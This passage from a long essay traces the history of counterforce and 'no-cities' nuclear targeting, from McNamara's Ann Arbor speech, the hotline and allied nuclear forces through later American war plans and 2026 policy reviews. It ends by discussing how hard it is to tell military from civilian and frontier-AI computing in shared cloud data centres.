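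LIN (1983) condensed Ball's paper for *ARMS-D Vol 1 #12*, a digest from an early online discussion group on arms. Ball estimated that the Soviet Union could wreck the American ability to make a coordinated and measured response with only 2 percent of its warheads, or about 140 of the roughly 7,000 strategic warheads it had at the time. It would aim them at command posts, control stations and the bases of the flying command posts, and explode a few at high altitude to disrupt radio. Many of the resulting failures would be small, such as a bomber group missing its mission or a submarine getting its orders late. But Soviet leaders looking for signs of restraint would then see a different attack from the one the president had ordered.

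Ball expected both people and equipment to cause problems. Leaders would have to make decisions after heavy casualties, with the public either demanding revenge or recoiling from the deaths, and some officers might quietly obstruct orders they disliked. A leader who expected to lose contact with his forces would want to use them while he could. Vulnerable missiles create the same pressure to fire early, and putting them in silos doesn't relieve it if the command posts remain exposed.

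Ball's argument does not weaken the threat of total retaliation, because he did not claim that a few explosions would destroy the command system or that an order for full retaliation would fail to arrive. He thought a president would in practice have only the two choices massive retaliation had offered, a very large strike or none, and that the West would do better to strengthen its conventional forces.

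The Reagan administration believed money could solve much of the problem, and had just announced a five-year, $18 billion programme to improve command and control, so that Washington could fire one or a few warning shots, wait for a limited reply and then respond in proportion. Ball had already argued that some of the limits were physical, since low-frequency radio needs large antennas and aircraft have to land. He also thought Moscow could cancel out improvements fairly cheaply.

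Carter had a better answer, suggesting that a president would probably want to make a limited response only after a limited attack, which would have done less damage to the command system. This argument is convincing for an exchange of a few warheads, but much less so for McNamara's doctrine, under which the two sides would attack each other's nuclear forces as a whole. Soviet planners in 1961 had also listed communications and government centres among their targets in Western Europe.

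Carter was not confident about small wars either. He complained that some strategists imagined nuclear war as a game of chess, in which both players see every piece and can make exactly the moves they want. He drew a chain of eight steps between a limited Soviet attack and a Soviet order to stop. Soviet forces carry out the attack as planned, American sensors record it accurately, American leaders understand what it means, their orders arrive, and American forces carry them out. Soviet sensors then record the reply, Soviet leaders understand it, and their order to stand down reaches their forces. He gave each step an arbitrary 10 percent chance of going wrong, so the war ends as planned with probability

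0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

Since he chose the 10 percent for illustration, other figures are worth trying. If the two sides go through the whole chain three times before they stop, the exponent rises from 8 to 24.

| Chance that each step fails | War goes as planned, one round | War goes as planned, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 92 percent | 79 percent |
| 5 percent | 66 percent | 29 percent |
| 10 percent | 43 percent | 8 percent |
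| 20 percent | 17 percent | 0.5 percent |

For restraint to have a 90 percent chance of surviving one exchange, each step could fail only about 1.3 percent of the time. This calculation overstates the risk because many failures would be harmless, and the enemy might never notice a lost order to a single squadron. But it also leaves out accumulating damage, which would raise the failure rate from round to round.

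Ball and Carter agreed more than this exchange suggests. With fifteen others, they wrote *Crisis Stability and Nuclear War* (Carter, Ball and colleagues, 1987), which recommended measures that the United States could take alone or with the Soviet Union. Carter thought better equipment was worth buying and considered it too extreme to say that it would only encourage an illusion of control. But he also wrote that no amount of effort could make a nuclear war predictable. His reply does not overturn Ball's conclusion about a war against all of the enemy's nuclear forces, which is what McNamara had proposed.

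### Somebody to answer the hotline

Schelling had worried that destroying the Soviet high command would leave nobody to order a cease-fire. The no-cities doctrine implicitly met part of this concern, because Moscow was both the largest Soviet city and the seat of government. American officers were still tempted to target the leadership, and later war plans did. In 1985 Carter pointed out the contradiction between Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger's desire for the means to end a major war on favourable terms and military leaders' suggestions that the United States might attack the Soviet leaders.

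Sparing the leaders would not be enough if the attack cut them off from their forces. A Soviet leader in an undamaged Kremlin who couldn't reach his submarines might accept a cease-fire and then break it without meaning to. Ball wrote that controlling escalation "requires both adversaries to exercise restraint" (quoted in Kampmark, *Des Ball*), so each side has an interest in keeping the other's command system working. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) considers the growing vulnerability of other countries' nuclear command systems more dangerous than the weaknesses of the American one, because a country that fears for its arsenal may protect it in ways that lead to accidental or unauthorised war.

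In 1962 the American and Soviet governments had no quick way to talk. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, writes that during the Cuban missile crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev had to improvise because ordinary diplomacy was too slow and formal, and that Kennedy's advisers had to guess at Soviet intentions from contradictory letters. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, soon called the hotline, which opened on 30 August. It was a teleprinter connection whose main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier.

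The hotline gave each government a fast, private way to explain an accident, deny an attack or propose a pause. It did not commit either government to spare cities, stop at any particular point or believe the other's messages. Brower's question of how one leader could convince the other that a cease-fire offer was not a trick remained just as hard to answer. In 1966 the staff of the Joint Chiefs wrote that the success of a controlled strategy depended in great measure on telling potential enemies as much as possible about American capabilities and intentions. This had to be done in peacetime, but Soviet spokesmen had refused to discuss limits.

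The hotline between Washington and Moscow was not built to survive a war. Carter wrote that every terminal in both countries was in a prime target area, and that the signals left through vulnerable landlines and satellite ground stations. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, a military target by any definition. The two sides could keep talking if they spared each other's capitals, but the line would probably fail when restraint broke down and they needed it most. By 1985 the two governments were adding equipment to send charts and maps, but they had repeatedly rejected a voice link because they feared that direct contact in a crisis would cause misunderstandings. Carter suggested two-way radio as a substitute after a nuclear exchange, since it required only that the atmosphere had recovered and that the two sides had agreed on it beforehand.

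### British and French weapons

Even a perfect link between Washington and Moscow would not have controlled other countries' nuclear weapons. If British bombers had attacked Moscow while the United States was still sparing Soviet cities, Soviet commanders might not have known whose bombers they were. They might not have cared either, since McNamara had said publicly that the alliance's campaign should be under one central direction. Destroying Moscow would also have eliminated much of what the American reserve was threatening. At Ann Arbor, McNamara called such an attack "tantamount to suicide" and warned that a small nuclear force would invite a pre-emptive strike if Moscow thought one likely.

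At first the British government had seemed content. On 9 May 1962, four days after the Athens speech, the Defence Minister, Harold Watkinson, told Parliament that he and McNamara were "in general agreement on all subjects" (Hansard, 1962). The public criticism at Ann Arbor was harder to accept. On 23 June, after protests from London, McNamara said in a clarification that he had not been referring to Britain, whose bombers operated as part of a coordinated Anglo-American force.

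This created a new difficulty for the Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, because a force whose safety depended on coordination could hardly be independent. According to Hansard, on 26 June Harold Wilson, for the Labour opposition, asked whether the government still wanted a deterrent that could operate alone and whether it thought it had one. Macmillan answered that the two countries planned their targets together in practice, but that British ministers were constitutionally free to decide. Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader, asked how that freedom could be reconciled with McNamara's position. "I am not responsible for what Mr. McNamara may have said," Macmillan replied. He relied on an understanding with Eisenhower, and then with Kennedy, that neither government would think of using such weapons anywhere without consulting the other.

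Watkinson's successor, Peter Thorneycroft, took the same position on 1 August. Hansard records that an MP asked him about the common interpretation that McNamara had moved to a first-strike strategy. Thorneycroft doubted that many people accepted it, and he agreed that Britain had both independence and the closest integration with its ally. Independence and integration would conflict only in a war in which Britain wanted to hit Soviet cities and the United States did not, a case that the no-cities doctrine made worth worrying about.

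Washington privately wanted Britain to give up its nuclear deterrent in the long run, a policy of April 1961 that Rusk cited in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to Secretary of Defense McNamara*. Yet in December 1962, after the United States had cancelled Skybolt, a missile Britain was counting on for its bombers, Kennedy agreed at Nassau to sell Macmillan Polaris missiles. Britain would assign its new submarines to NATO except where supreme national interests were at stake. In the parliamentary debate that followed, recorded in Hansard, Labour condemned "the illusion of an independent British nuclear deterrent". But the exception left Britain some independence, because a government whose cities were burning would certainly think its supreme interests were at stake. Hansard (1963) shows that by May 1963 the existing bombers were on similar terms, under NATO's supreme commander for alliance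 operations and under British command for national purposes.

France received no exemption. According to a British record published by the National Security Archive, Kennedy and McNamara resented and distrusted French and German nuclear intentions, and McNamara thought the arrangements with Britain would not be a sufficient safeguard if applied to France. Days after Ann Arbor, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962), Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, in Paris that a partial or separate nuclear war was technically impossible. Rusk asked whether France saw its force as a "trigger", meaning a way to start a nuclear war that the Americans would have to join. Couve de Murville replied, "No. We're not that silly."

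He thought separate use was unlikely but possible in theory. If Soviet conventional forces conquered the continent, he said, Britain might want to use its weapons when it faced invasion. Rusk objected that a nuclear war would have begun long before then. Couve de Murville conceded that the French force would not add much to American striking power, and he was ready to consider a combined target list, which could have met part of McNamara's concern by assigning French bombers to airfields. But he insisted that the force would be independent until agreements settled its use.

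Some supporters of President Charles de Gaulle were less reassuring. The Spectator (1965) reported that they openly said France would use its prospective power to sabotage American strategy and force the Americans to reconsider it. They objected particularly to the Ann Arbor speech. France expected to have 54 nuclear-armed Mirage bombers by the end of that year. These spokesmen may have been boasting, and Couve de Murville's private denial deserves some weight. But even an insincere threat could weaken the bargain, because Moscow had less to gain by sparing American cities if it thought France might attack Soviet ones whatever Washington did.

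### Whether sparing Soviet cities exposed Europe

Many Europeans also disliked the bargain itself. They wanted Soviet leaders to believe that invading West Germany would lead to the destruction of Moscow and Leningrad. Under the no-cities doctrine, the Soviets would first lose airfields and missile sites, and they might accept those losses for a quick victory. The two superpowers might even spare each other's cities while fighting a nuclear war across Europe, where military targets and towns were close together. McNamara's proposal could therefore look like a plan to confine the war to Europe.

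The objection is serious, but the old threat lost much of its credibility once Soviet missiles could reach New York. De Gaulle trusted neither threat. He told a press conference in January 1963 that nobody could say whether, when or how American nuclear weapons would be used to defend Europe, and he concluded that France needed its own.

The United States, which had about 5,000 nuclear weapons in Europe at the time, tried to reassure its allies by promising to consult them. NATO ministers had approved guidelines at Athens under which the United States and Britain would consult them before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, "if time permits", according to a National Security Archive text reposted by Gilan. The guidelines recognised that a clear Soviet nuclear attack on Western Europe, the war Europeans feared most, would leave no time to consult.

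In December 1963 McNamara addressed the fear of abandonment in a speech to NATO ministers, reproduced in Coleman's *Robert McNamara's Report to NATO in December 1963*. He said that American forces could cover all the urgent Soviet military targets open to attack, including the forces that threatened Western Europe. He added that a conflict in which Soviet medium-range missiles were appropriate targets could not be confined to Europe, because the whole American force would be available for it. He acknowledged that many Soviet weapons on submarines and mobile launchers could not be located, and that even in favourable conditions tens of millions of Americans and somewhat more West Europeans could die.

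This was probably the best reassurance he could offer, but it worked against the no-cities doctrine. To convince the allies, he had to say that a nuclear war in Europe would not stay there, while limiting a war required points at which it might stop. He also doubted that anyone could control the use of smaller weapons, and told the ministers that Soviet forces might not be able or willing to reply to battlefield nuclear weapons in a way that avoided rapid escalation.

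*The Great Strategy Debate* (Kugler, 1991), a RAND history of these quarrels, describes how badly they strained American relations with Britain, West Germany and France. Kugler thinks NATO came out stronger, partly because a larger West German army made a conventional defence more plausible. In 1967 NATO adopted flexible response, a strategy of avoiding the use of nuclear weapons if possible, delaying it if not, and then using them in a controlled way. France had left NATO's military command the year before, and its nuclear force remained under national control.

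## What McNamara withdrew and what stayed in the war plans

By the time NATO adopted flexible response in 1967, McNamara had stopped recommending the no-cities doctrine years earlier and was telling audiences that deterrence rested on the ability to destroy Soviet society. The war plan had changed much less than his speeches, and a president could still order an attack on Soviet forces while withholding attacks on cities.

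### Why McNamara stopped promoting the doctrine

Shapley writes that McNamara had been backing away from the policy almost since he announced it, because it had caused him nothing but problems. The British and French governments resented his attack on their independent forces, and Soviet spokesmen cited the speech as proof of a planned first strike. He had more serious trouble at home, where the Air Force took the doctrine as a reason to buy more missiles and bombers.

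The no-cities doctrine gave the Air Force a sound argument for more weapons. If the aim in a nuclear war was to destroy the enemy's forces, every new Soviet missile was another target and a reason for several more American warheads. General Power, the SAC commander, had talked of needing 10,000 Minuteman missiles. In November 1962 McNamara warned Kennedy in a budget memorandum that the Air Force's proposals aimed at a first-strike capability, which he thought out of reach and did not want to pay for. Sokolovsky's accusation was therefore closer to the truth about the Air Force than about McNamara. According to Fred Kaplan, McNamara told the services early in 1963 to stop using the doctrine to justify their requests.

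The survivors formula, N × (1 − p)^n, explains why such requests had no natural limit. Suppose that each American warhead has a one-half chance of destroying a silo, and that the Air Force wants no more than 30 Soviet missiles to survive. If N is the number of Soviet silos, the number of warheads it needs is

W = N × log₂(N / 30)

| Soviet missiles in silos | American warheads needed |
|---|---|
| 300 | about 1,000 |
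| 600 | about 2,600 |
| 1,000 | about 5,060 |

The Soviet force slightly more than triples between the first row and the last, while the American requirement grows fivefold. More accurate warheads would lower every figure in the second column, but the requirement would still grow faster than the Soviet force.

The Soviet Union went from about 220 ICBMs in 1965 to more than 1,000 in 1969, most of them in silos, while the United States stopped at 1,054. Leitenberg quotes a 1979 interview in which Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's former National Security Adviser, recalled that the Soviet Union had 60 to 70 truly strategic weapons at the time of the Cuban missile crisis and the United States had about 2,000. (McNamara's higher figures for both sides presumably include weapons that Kissinger left out.) By 1973, Kissinger said, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 ICBMs.

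A Pentagon study also concluded that whatever the United States spent on limiting damage, the Soviet Union could overwhelm it at less expense with a larger attack. Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer, joined the staff of Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, in the summer of 1962. Brown had him compare every way of reducing American losses, including missiles that could hit Soviet weapons, air and missile defences, warning systems and fallout shelters. The work took most of a year. Kent (2008) describes the main finding in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*. The study moved policy towards protecting a second-strike force and away from trying to limit damage.

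### Assured destruction as a limit on spending

McNamara needed a standard for how many weapons were enough, and he chose assured destruction, the ability to destroy an attacker's society even after absorbing its first strike. In a draft memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson dated 3 December 1964, he set the standard at destroying 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industry, according to Payne, Harvey and colleagues (2023) in *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for “Tripolar” Deterrence*. In testimony two months later he raised the figures to between a quarter and a third of the population and two thirds of industry, but he afterwards returned to the lower ones.

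The percentages came largely from estimates of what additional warheads would achieve, not from any knowledge of how many deaths Soviet leaders would accept. The estimates counted only warheads that reached their targets. Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's systems analysis office, and his colleague Wayne Smith later published them in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971).

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
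|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 percent | 59 percent |
| 200 | 21 percent | 72 percent |
| 400 | 30 percent | 76 percent |
| 800 | 39 percent | 77 percent |
| 1,200 | 44 percent | 77 percent |

Increasing the number of delivered warheads from 100 to 200 adds about 15 million deaths. Adding 400 more to a force of 800 adds only about 13 million and destroys no more industry. McNamara's standard corresponds to 200 to 300 delivered warheads, roughly where each additional warhead begins to add less damage.

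Leitenberg explains why this standard stayed the same while counterforce requirements kept rising. Cities do not move, an attacker can count them, and without active defences he can calculate fairly easily how many weapons would destroy them. Counterforce requirements depend on the number of enemy silos, their hardness, whether the enemy fires on warning, and whether the enemy has already attacked one's own force. An enemy can change most of these within a few years. In late 1964 McNamara cut the planned Minuteman force from 1,200 missiles to 1,000. Enthoven and Smith wrote that he stopped there, with 41 Polaris submarines and about 500 bombers, mainly because more weapons would not have been worth the cost.

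McNamara gave his fullest public explanation of the new policy in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He called assured destruction "the very essence of the whole deterrence concept" and argued that neither superpower could acquire a first-strike capability in the foreseeable future. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, who disliked the policy, called it mutual assured destruction so that he could abbreviate it to MAD.

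McNamara had a good answer to the Air Force in assured destruction, but it did not help a president decide what to do if deterrence failed. Carrying out the threat would kill some 50 million Soviet citizens and invite the destruction of American cities, the problem Kaysen had raised over Berlin. McNamara could accept this gap because he used the standard to decide how many weapons to buy, and his planners did not have to follow it when choosing targets. Payne and his co-authors note that in less public settings he acknowledged that American planning included large counterforce options.

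### How McNamara later described Ann Arbor

In 1986 interviews for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, a television history made by the Boston station WGBH, McNamara said that the Ann Arbor speech had not been a shift to counterforce. He called the no-cities idea "perhaps even a questionable doctrine then".

The denial is partly right. Most of SIOP-62's aiming points were already military, and Leitenberg concludes from declassified records that American targeting had been essentially counterforce since the early 1950s. The speech added a declared policy of making Soviet forces the principal objective and leaving the cities for later. McNamara's staff had also worked on new options for the war plan before he spoke, so the doctrine was not confined to the commencement address.

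McNamara's own beliefs may partly explain why he distanced himself from the speech. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1983, he wrote that he had privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, under any circumstances. If so, his public promise to answer "a major attack on the Alliance" by striking Soviet forces included non-nuclear attacks, to which he would have advised the president not to respond with nuclear weapons, though the allies and the Soviet General Staff could not have known that.

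In WGBH's *Interview with Robert McNamara, 1986*, recorded on 31 October, McNamara also argued that the United States would suffer essentially the same damage whether it struck first or retaliated. In February 1962 his office had estimated that a surprise first strike would save many American lives. Both claims could have been true when they were made, because by 1986 the Soviet Union had about 10,000 strategic warheads. An American strike that destroyed 90 percent of them would have left 1,000, enough to destroy every large American city.

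### The options that stayed in the SIOP

SIOP-63 took effect in August 1962, a few weeks after Ann Arbor. Kaplan and Desmond Ball, in their histories of the period, describe its five strikes as a sequence in which each added targets to the one before:

- Soviet strategic nuclear forces, such as missile sites, bomber bases and submarine bases;
- air defences away from cities;
- air defences near cities;
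- command and control centres;
- a general attack that included cities and industry.

A president could stop before the last item or leave out China or individual countries in Eastern Europe, and he would have a reserve. Kaysen and Kaufmann had asked for most of this in 1961, and McNamara kept it when he changed his speeches. When officers briefed Nixon on the plan in January 1969, it divided targets into three groups, code-named Alpha (nuclear forces away from cities), Bravo (other military targets away from cities), and Charlie (military and industrial targets within cities). Nixon could order Alpha alone, Alpha and Bravo, or all three.

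Nixon and Kissinger were nonetheless appalled, because even the smallest of these options required an enormous attack. A strike on Alpha targets would have dropped well over a thousand weapons on the Soviet Union and produced correspondingly heavy fallout. In 1973 Kissinger told officials that having no option except killing 80 million people was "the height of immorality", according to a record the National Security Archive later published. His remark was unfair to the plan on paper, which did allow a president to leave out the cities. But he was right that the options offered little to a president who wanted to negotiate, because the Soviet government would have had to recognise restraint in an attack that killed tens of millions of its citizens.

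### Schlesinger's limited options

James Schlesinger, a former RAND strategist, became Secretary of Defense in July 1973. On 10 January 1974 he announced a change in targeting, and a week later Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242). Nixon wanted plans for limited attacks that would show an enemy American resolve and a desire for restraint. Planners were to leave some vital targets untouched as hostages, keep survivable weapons in reserve, and control the pace of attacks so that the enemy had time to reconsider. If escalation could not be stopped, American forces would attack whatever the Soviet Union needed to recover as a major power. SIOP-5, which implemented these instructions, took effect in 1976.

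Schelling had described almost every element of Schlesinger's approach in 1966. The main change from Ann Arbor was scale. McNamara's first blow would have hit Soviet nuclear forces as a whole, whereas Schlesinger wanted options that might use a handful of weapons. Schlesinger also said the United States could not acquire a disarming first strike against the Soviet Union and preferred that neither side try. His approach was close to what Osgood had asked for in 1962, and it had a better chance of surviving the failures of command that Ball and Carter would describe.

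Soviet leaders and analysts still objected. At the Moscow summit in June 1974, Leonid Brezhnev strongly criticised the policy as a threat to Soviet forces. That November, Mikhail Milshtein and Leo Semeiko, two analysts at the Soviet institute for the study of the United States, wrote in its journal that nobody could keep a nuclear war within agreed rules and that planning for a limited one made nuclear war look acceptable. Soviet writers had made the same argument against McNamara a decade earlier. It was harder to accuse the United States of planning a first strike when the option was to fire ten warheads, but Schlesinger also wanted more accurate missiles, which could be used in either a limited strike or a first strike.

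Some Americans feared that the Soviet Union would use the same logic against them. From about 1970 both sides began to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile (known as MIRV), so that a single missile could attack several silos. Leitenberg calculated that the Soviet Union came to have enough accurate warheads to aim two at every American silo, while the United States, which had fewer ICBM warheads and faced many more silos, could not do the same. He also reports that Soviet doctrine called for nuclear pre-emption until at least 1968–69 and apparently until 1975.

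Paul Nitze, a veteran Pentagon official, argued that Moscow might destroy most American ICBMs with a small part of its own force. An American president would then be afraid to retaliate, because the rest of the Soviet force could still destroy American cities. Nitze thought the expectation of this outcome would be enough for Moscow to extract political concessions. In his scenario, the Soviet Union would offer the no-cities bargain by attacking missiles first, and the United States would accept it by not retaliating.

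Leitenberg contrasts this view with that of Richard Garwin, Paul Warnke, Herbert Scoville, McGeorge Bundy and Bernard Brodie. They doubted that such an attack would work, and they argued that no Soviet leader could count on the Americans not to respond. Many American warheads were on submarines, which the attack would not hit. Their argument that Moscow would not have dared to attack is convincing. It also counts against American plans for the same kind of war, because a president who attacked Soviet silos could not assume that Soviet leaders would hold back to save their cities. In 1983 a commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a former National Security Adviser, concluded that the country could live with vulnerable silos as long as its other weapons survived.

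### PD-59 and the threat to Soviet leaders

President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) on 25 July 1980, and its contents reached the newspapers within two weeks. Carter wanted forces that could fight well enough to deny the Soviet Union its war aims. He wanted attack options planned in advance and the ability to draw up new ones quickly during a war. The main targets were nuclear forces, military command and communications, other military forces, and the industry that directly supported them. Carter also told planners to choose methods that would limit damage to cities and the general population. Harold Brown, by then Secretary of Defense, said that the directive refined existing policy, but he told the Naval War College that August that a controlled strike would very likely escalate to full-scale nuclear war.

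PD-59 also called for options to attack the Soviet system of political control, on the reasoning that Soviet leaders cared more about their power than about their people, so an effective deterrent had to threaten that power. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's Secretary of Defense, put the Soviet leadership "itself" first on his list of what the United States should threaten. Payne's group quotes him with approval and argues that authoritarian governments treat their populations as instruments of the state, to be expended when necessary.

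This argument weakens the no-cities bargain more than its supporters usually admit. If Soviet leaders placed little value on their own cities, an American promise to spare those cities would give them little reason to spare American ones. The evidence for such indifference is mixed. Payne and his co-authors cite remarks attributed to Mao Zedong about losing hundreds of millions of people, but Brezhnev trembled during an exercise in which he had to approve a missile launch.

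A government could hold the leaders hostage by threatening their bunkers without yet attacking them. This would apply Schelling's method to a different target, and it is consistent as long as the attack is only threatened. But planners under PD-59 were also to attack military command and communications, which in Moscow shared buildings, cables and bunkers with the political leadership. An early attack on these military targets would have raised Schelling's dilemma about the Soviet high command.

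Some strategists did not want a bargain, because a government that aims to abolish its enemy has no terms to offer. In their 1980 article "Victory Is Possible", Keith Payne and Colin Gray proposed planning to destroy the Soviet state's ability to govern and relying on defences to keep American deaths to a tolerable level.

The Soviet press denounced PD-59 as making nuclear war easier to start. In February 1981 Brezhnev told the Communist Party congress that talk of limited nuclear war was meant to deceive people into accepting such a war, and that a "limited" war in Europe would destroy European civilisation from the outset. If Soviet leaders had been considering restraint, they had a reason not to admit it, as Schelling had observed. But the United States had offered three versions of the idea in eighteen years without persuading the Soviet government to endorse any of them.

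### American policy in 2026

The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) is the latest public version of American guidance on using nuclear weapons. It is an unclassified summary for Congress of instructions that President Joe Biden had issued in secret. Mount and Kristensen (2024), in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, count Biden's guidance as the fourth revision since the end of the Cold War.

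The department told Congress that the United States would maintain counterforce capabilities to reduce an enemy's ability to use nuclear weapons, and that it did not rely on "a counter-value or minimum-deterrence approach". Minimum deterrence means keeping only the force needed to threaten a few cities. All nuclear plans must follow the law of war. If war comes, the United States aims to end it at the lowest possible level of damage, on the best terms available. Plans for answering a limited attack must include a way to manage escalation. The department also wanted less pressure to launch while under attack, a goal McNamara had pursued with submarines and silos.

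Kaufmann would have recognised nearly all of this, but the department does not offer to spare an enemy's cities on condition that he spare American ones. The restraint is a legal duty, which the United States owes whatever the enemy does. That removes the suspicion that the promise is a trick to gain time, but it weakens the incentive McNamara described, because the United States can't use its reserve to hold a population hostage if it has sworn never to attack populations. The law does allow attacks on military targets inside cities, so an enemy would still have plenty to fear.

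Officials have acknowledged that they do not know whether any of this would work. Soofer and Costlow (2022), in *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy*, observe that neither the 2013 nor the 2020 report expressed confidence that anyone could control nuclear escalation, though officials thought it would be imprudent not to try.

Payne, John Harvey, Franklin Miller and Robert Soofer, all former Pentagon officials, have written the fullest recent defence of counterforce that avoids cities. They wrote it for the National Institute for Public Policy, which Payne helped to found. They repeat Kaufmann's argument that threats against cities lack credibility, especially in a quarrel over an ally. They also argue that deliberately killing civilians is illegal and immoral, and that attacks on cities would kill many millions more people than attacks on forces. This last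 claim is their strongest, and it agrees with the government's estimates, at least for strikes that use air bursts. As an example of restraint in practice, they quote General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander in 1986, who said he would not fire a nuclear weapon into a city or strike a military target nearby if a large percentage of civilians would die.

They are less convincing about stability. They write that a counterforce policy does not require the ability to destroy the Russian or Chinese deterrent, and that it has done little visible harm in four decades. But the Pentagon says the purpose of counterforce is to reduce what the enemy can fire, and a Chinese planner cannot reliably know where the reduction will stop. The absence of war in those decades proves little either way, as they partly concede, though they put the burden of proof on their critics.

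*U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), an article from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control, describes damage limitation as a key driver of arms racing. Payne's group argues instead that the Soviet Union built its forces for its own reasons, and quotes Brown's remark that "when we stop building, they nevertheless continue to build". History partly supports both views. General Babadzhanyan's secret article of 1961 shows that Soviet generals did fear an American counterforce strike, but a government can share that fear and still want more missiles for other purposes.

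Leitenberg argued in a 1985 study, reissued in 2026, that nobody can state how much counterforce capability a country has, because it depends on who fires first, how the enemy responds to warning of an attack, and how well weapons work in a massive attack, which no one has ever tried. He thought most published estimates greatly exaggerated how many American ICBMs a Soviet attack would destroy, and he thought it equally unclear how well an American attack on Soviet silos would work. His figures are forty years old and today's missiles are far more accurate, but his point about untested conditions still holds.

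Some supporters of counterforce do not rule out targeting cities. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who had argued for accurate low-yield bombs, recommended in 2023 that the United States be ready to target cities in "the most extreme circumstances", as Payne and his co-authors note with disapproval.

The Trump administration is now reviewing the guidance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators on 3 March 2026 that he planned no new Nuclear Posture Review, the usual public statement of policy, because he considered the 2018 one sufficient. On 5 August he told a conference in Omaha that officials were taking another look at the employment guidance. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a recording in which he announced no change in policy and said the public would not see the review.

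Colby wants more ways to use nuclear weapons on a small scale. Xiaodon Liang, in the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), expects this to mean more types of tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields. Liang also cites an NBC News report that the review will give less weight to damage limitation by strategic forces. Officials have not confirmed this, though Colby came close when he said of the United States and China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate".

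If the report is right, the Pentagon will keep the part of the 1962 proposal that concerned stopping a war and put less effort into disarming the enemy. Schelling had argued that the two goals could be separated. The change would also ease a problem McNamara knew well. China's growing force, added to Russia's, gives planners more silos to target and Congress a reason to buy more warheads. Supporters of a larger force object that small nuclear threats are credible only if the United States is superior at every higher level, since otherwise the enemy can escalate in reply.

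Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, both Democrats, object to the small weapons themselves. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, they called the weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction" and warned that leaders may see them as more usable. Brower had raised the same objection to McNamara's doctrine. It is stronger for weapons meant for a regional war, where a president is more likely to face the choice of using them. Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, said that declared policy would stay the same, but gave little indication of whether the United States would use the new weapons first or only in response.

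## Where military, civilian and frontier AI work shares computing

The no-cities bargain depended on telling military targets from civilian ones. In 1962 that was already hard for bases close to towns, though a photograph would show which was the runway and which was the town. Data centres are harder to sort, because armed forces, ordinary businesses and AI developers rent computing from the same few companies, sometimes in the same buildings, and a satellite photograph shows only a roof and some cooling equipment. But the sharing takes several forms, and the American armed forces keep more of their work separate than some writers suggest.

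### Cloud regions and training campuses

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. Cloud companies rent out these computers over a network. They group their data centres into regions, each with many buildings in one part of the world, and customers typically choose the nearest region to keep delays short, according to The Intercept, an American investigative news site. Most customers share hardware. Software divides each server into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, so a hospital's records system and a shop's website can run on the same processor without either customer knowing.

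Frontier AI developers need a different kind of site to train their models. Training adjusts a model's billions of parameters by running enormous quantities of data through it. The chips must constantly exchange results, so developers put them on one campus or a few closely linked ones. Inference, which means running the finished model, needs only a small group of machines for each request, and a company can copy the model to as many places as it likes. Users notice delays in inference, which makes sites near them attractive, while training is far less tied to location, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Developers can therefore put training campuses wherever they find power and land.

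Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. The Project Rainier campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, draws an estimated 751 megawatts, and the campus that OpenAI and Oracle run in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295. Those two figures come from research at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, described in Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. A city the size of Dayton, Ohio, needs about 100 megawatts, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*.

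Nobody can hide a building that uses as much electricity as several cities. Outsiders can often tell an AI campus from an ordinary data centre, because its densest racks need liquid cooling and older buildings can't run them without reconstruction. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next, and developers also use a great deal of inference in their own research.

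Experts disagree even about the overall balance between training and inference. The Brookings paper cites the International Energy Agency, which wrote in 2026 that AI's energy use had "shifted decisively from training to inference", and the consultancy McKinsey, which expected inference to overtake training from 2027. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found the trend unclear in August 2025, because higher demand could persuade developers to train still larger models. Given this disagreement, an attacker can't safely assume that a large campus only trains frontier models.

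### Defence work on commercial clouds

The Pentagon buys most directly from commercial clouds through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a ten-year contract worth up to $9 billion, awarded in 2022 to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The contract covers every level of classification, from public websites to top-secret work. The four companies compete for individual orders. MeriTalk's *DISA Rebrands JWCC Next as Unified Cloud Marketplace* reports that these orders had passed $3.9 billion in total. In June 2026 the Department of the Navy announced orders with all four companies.

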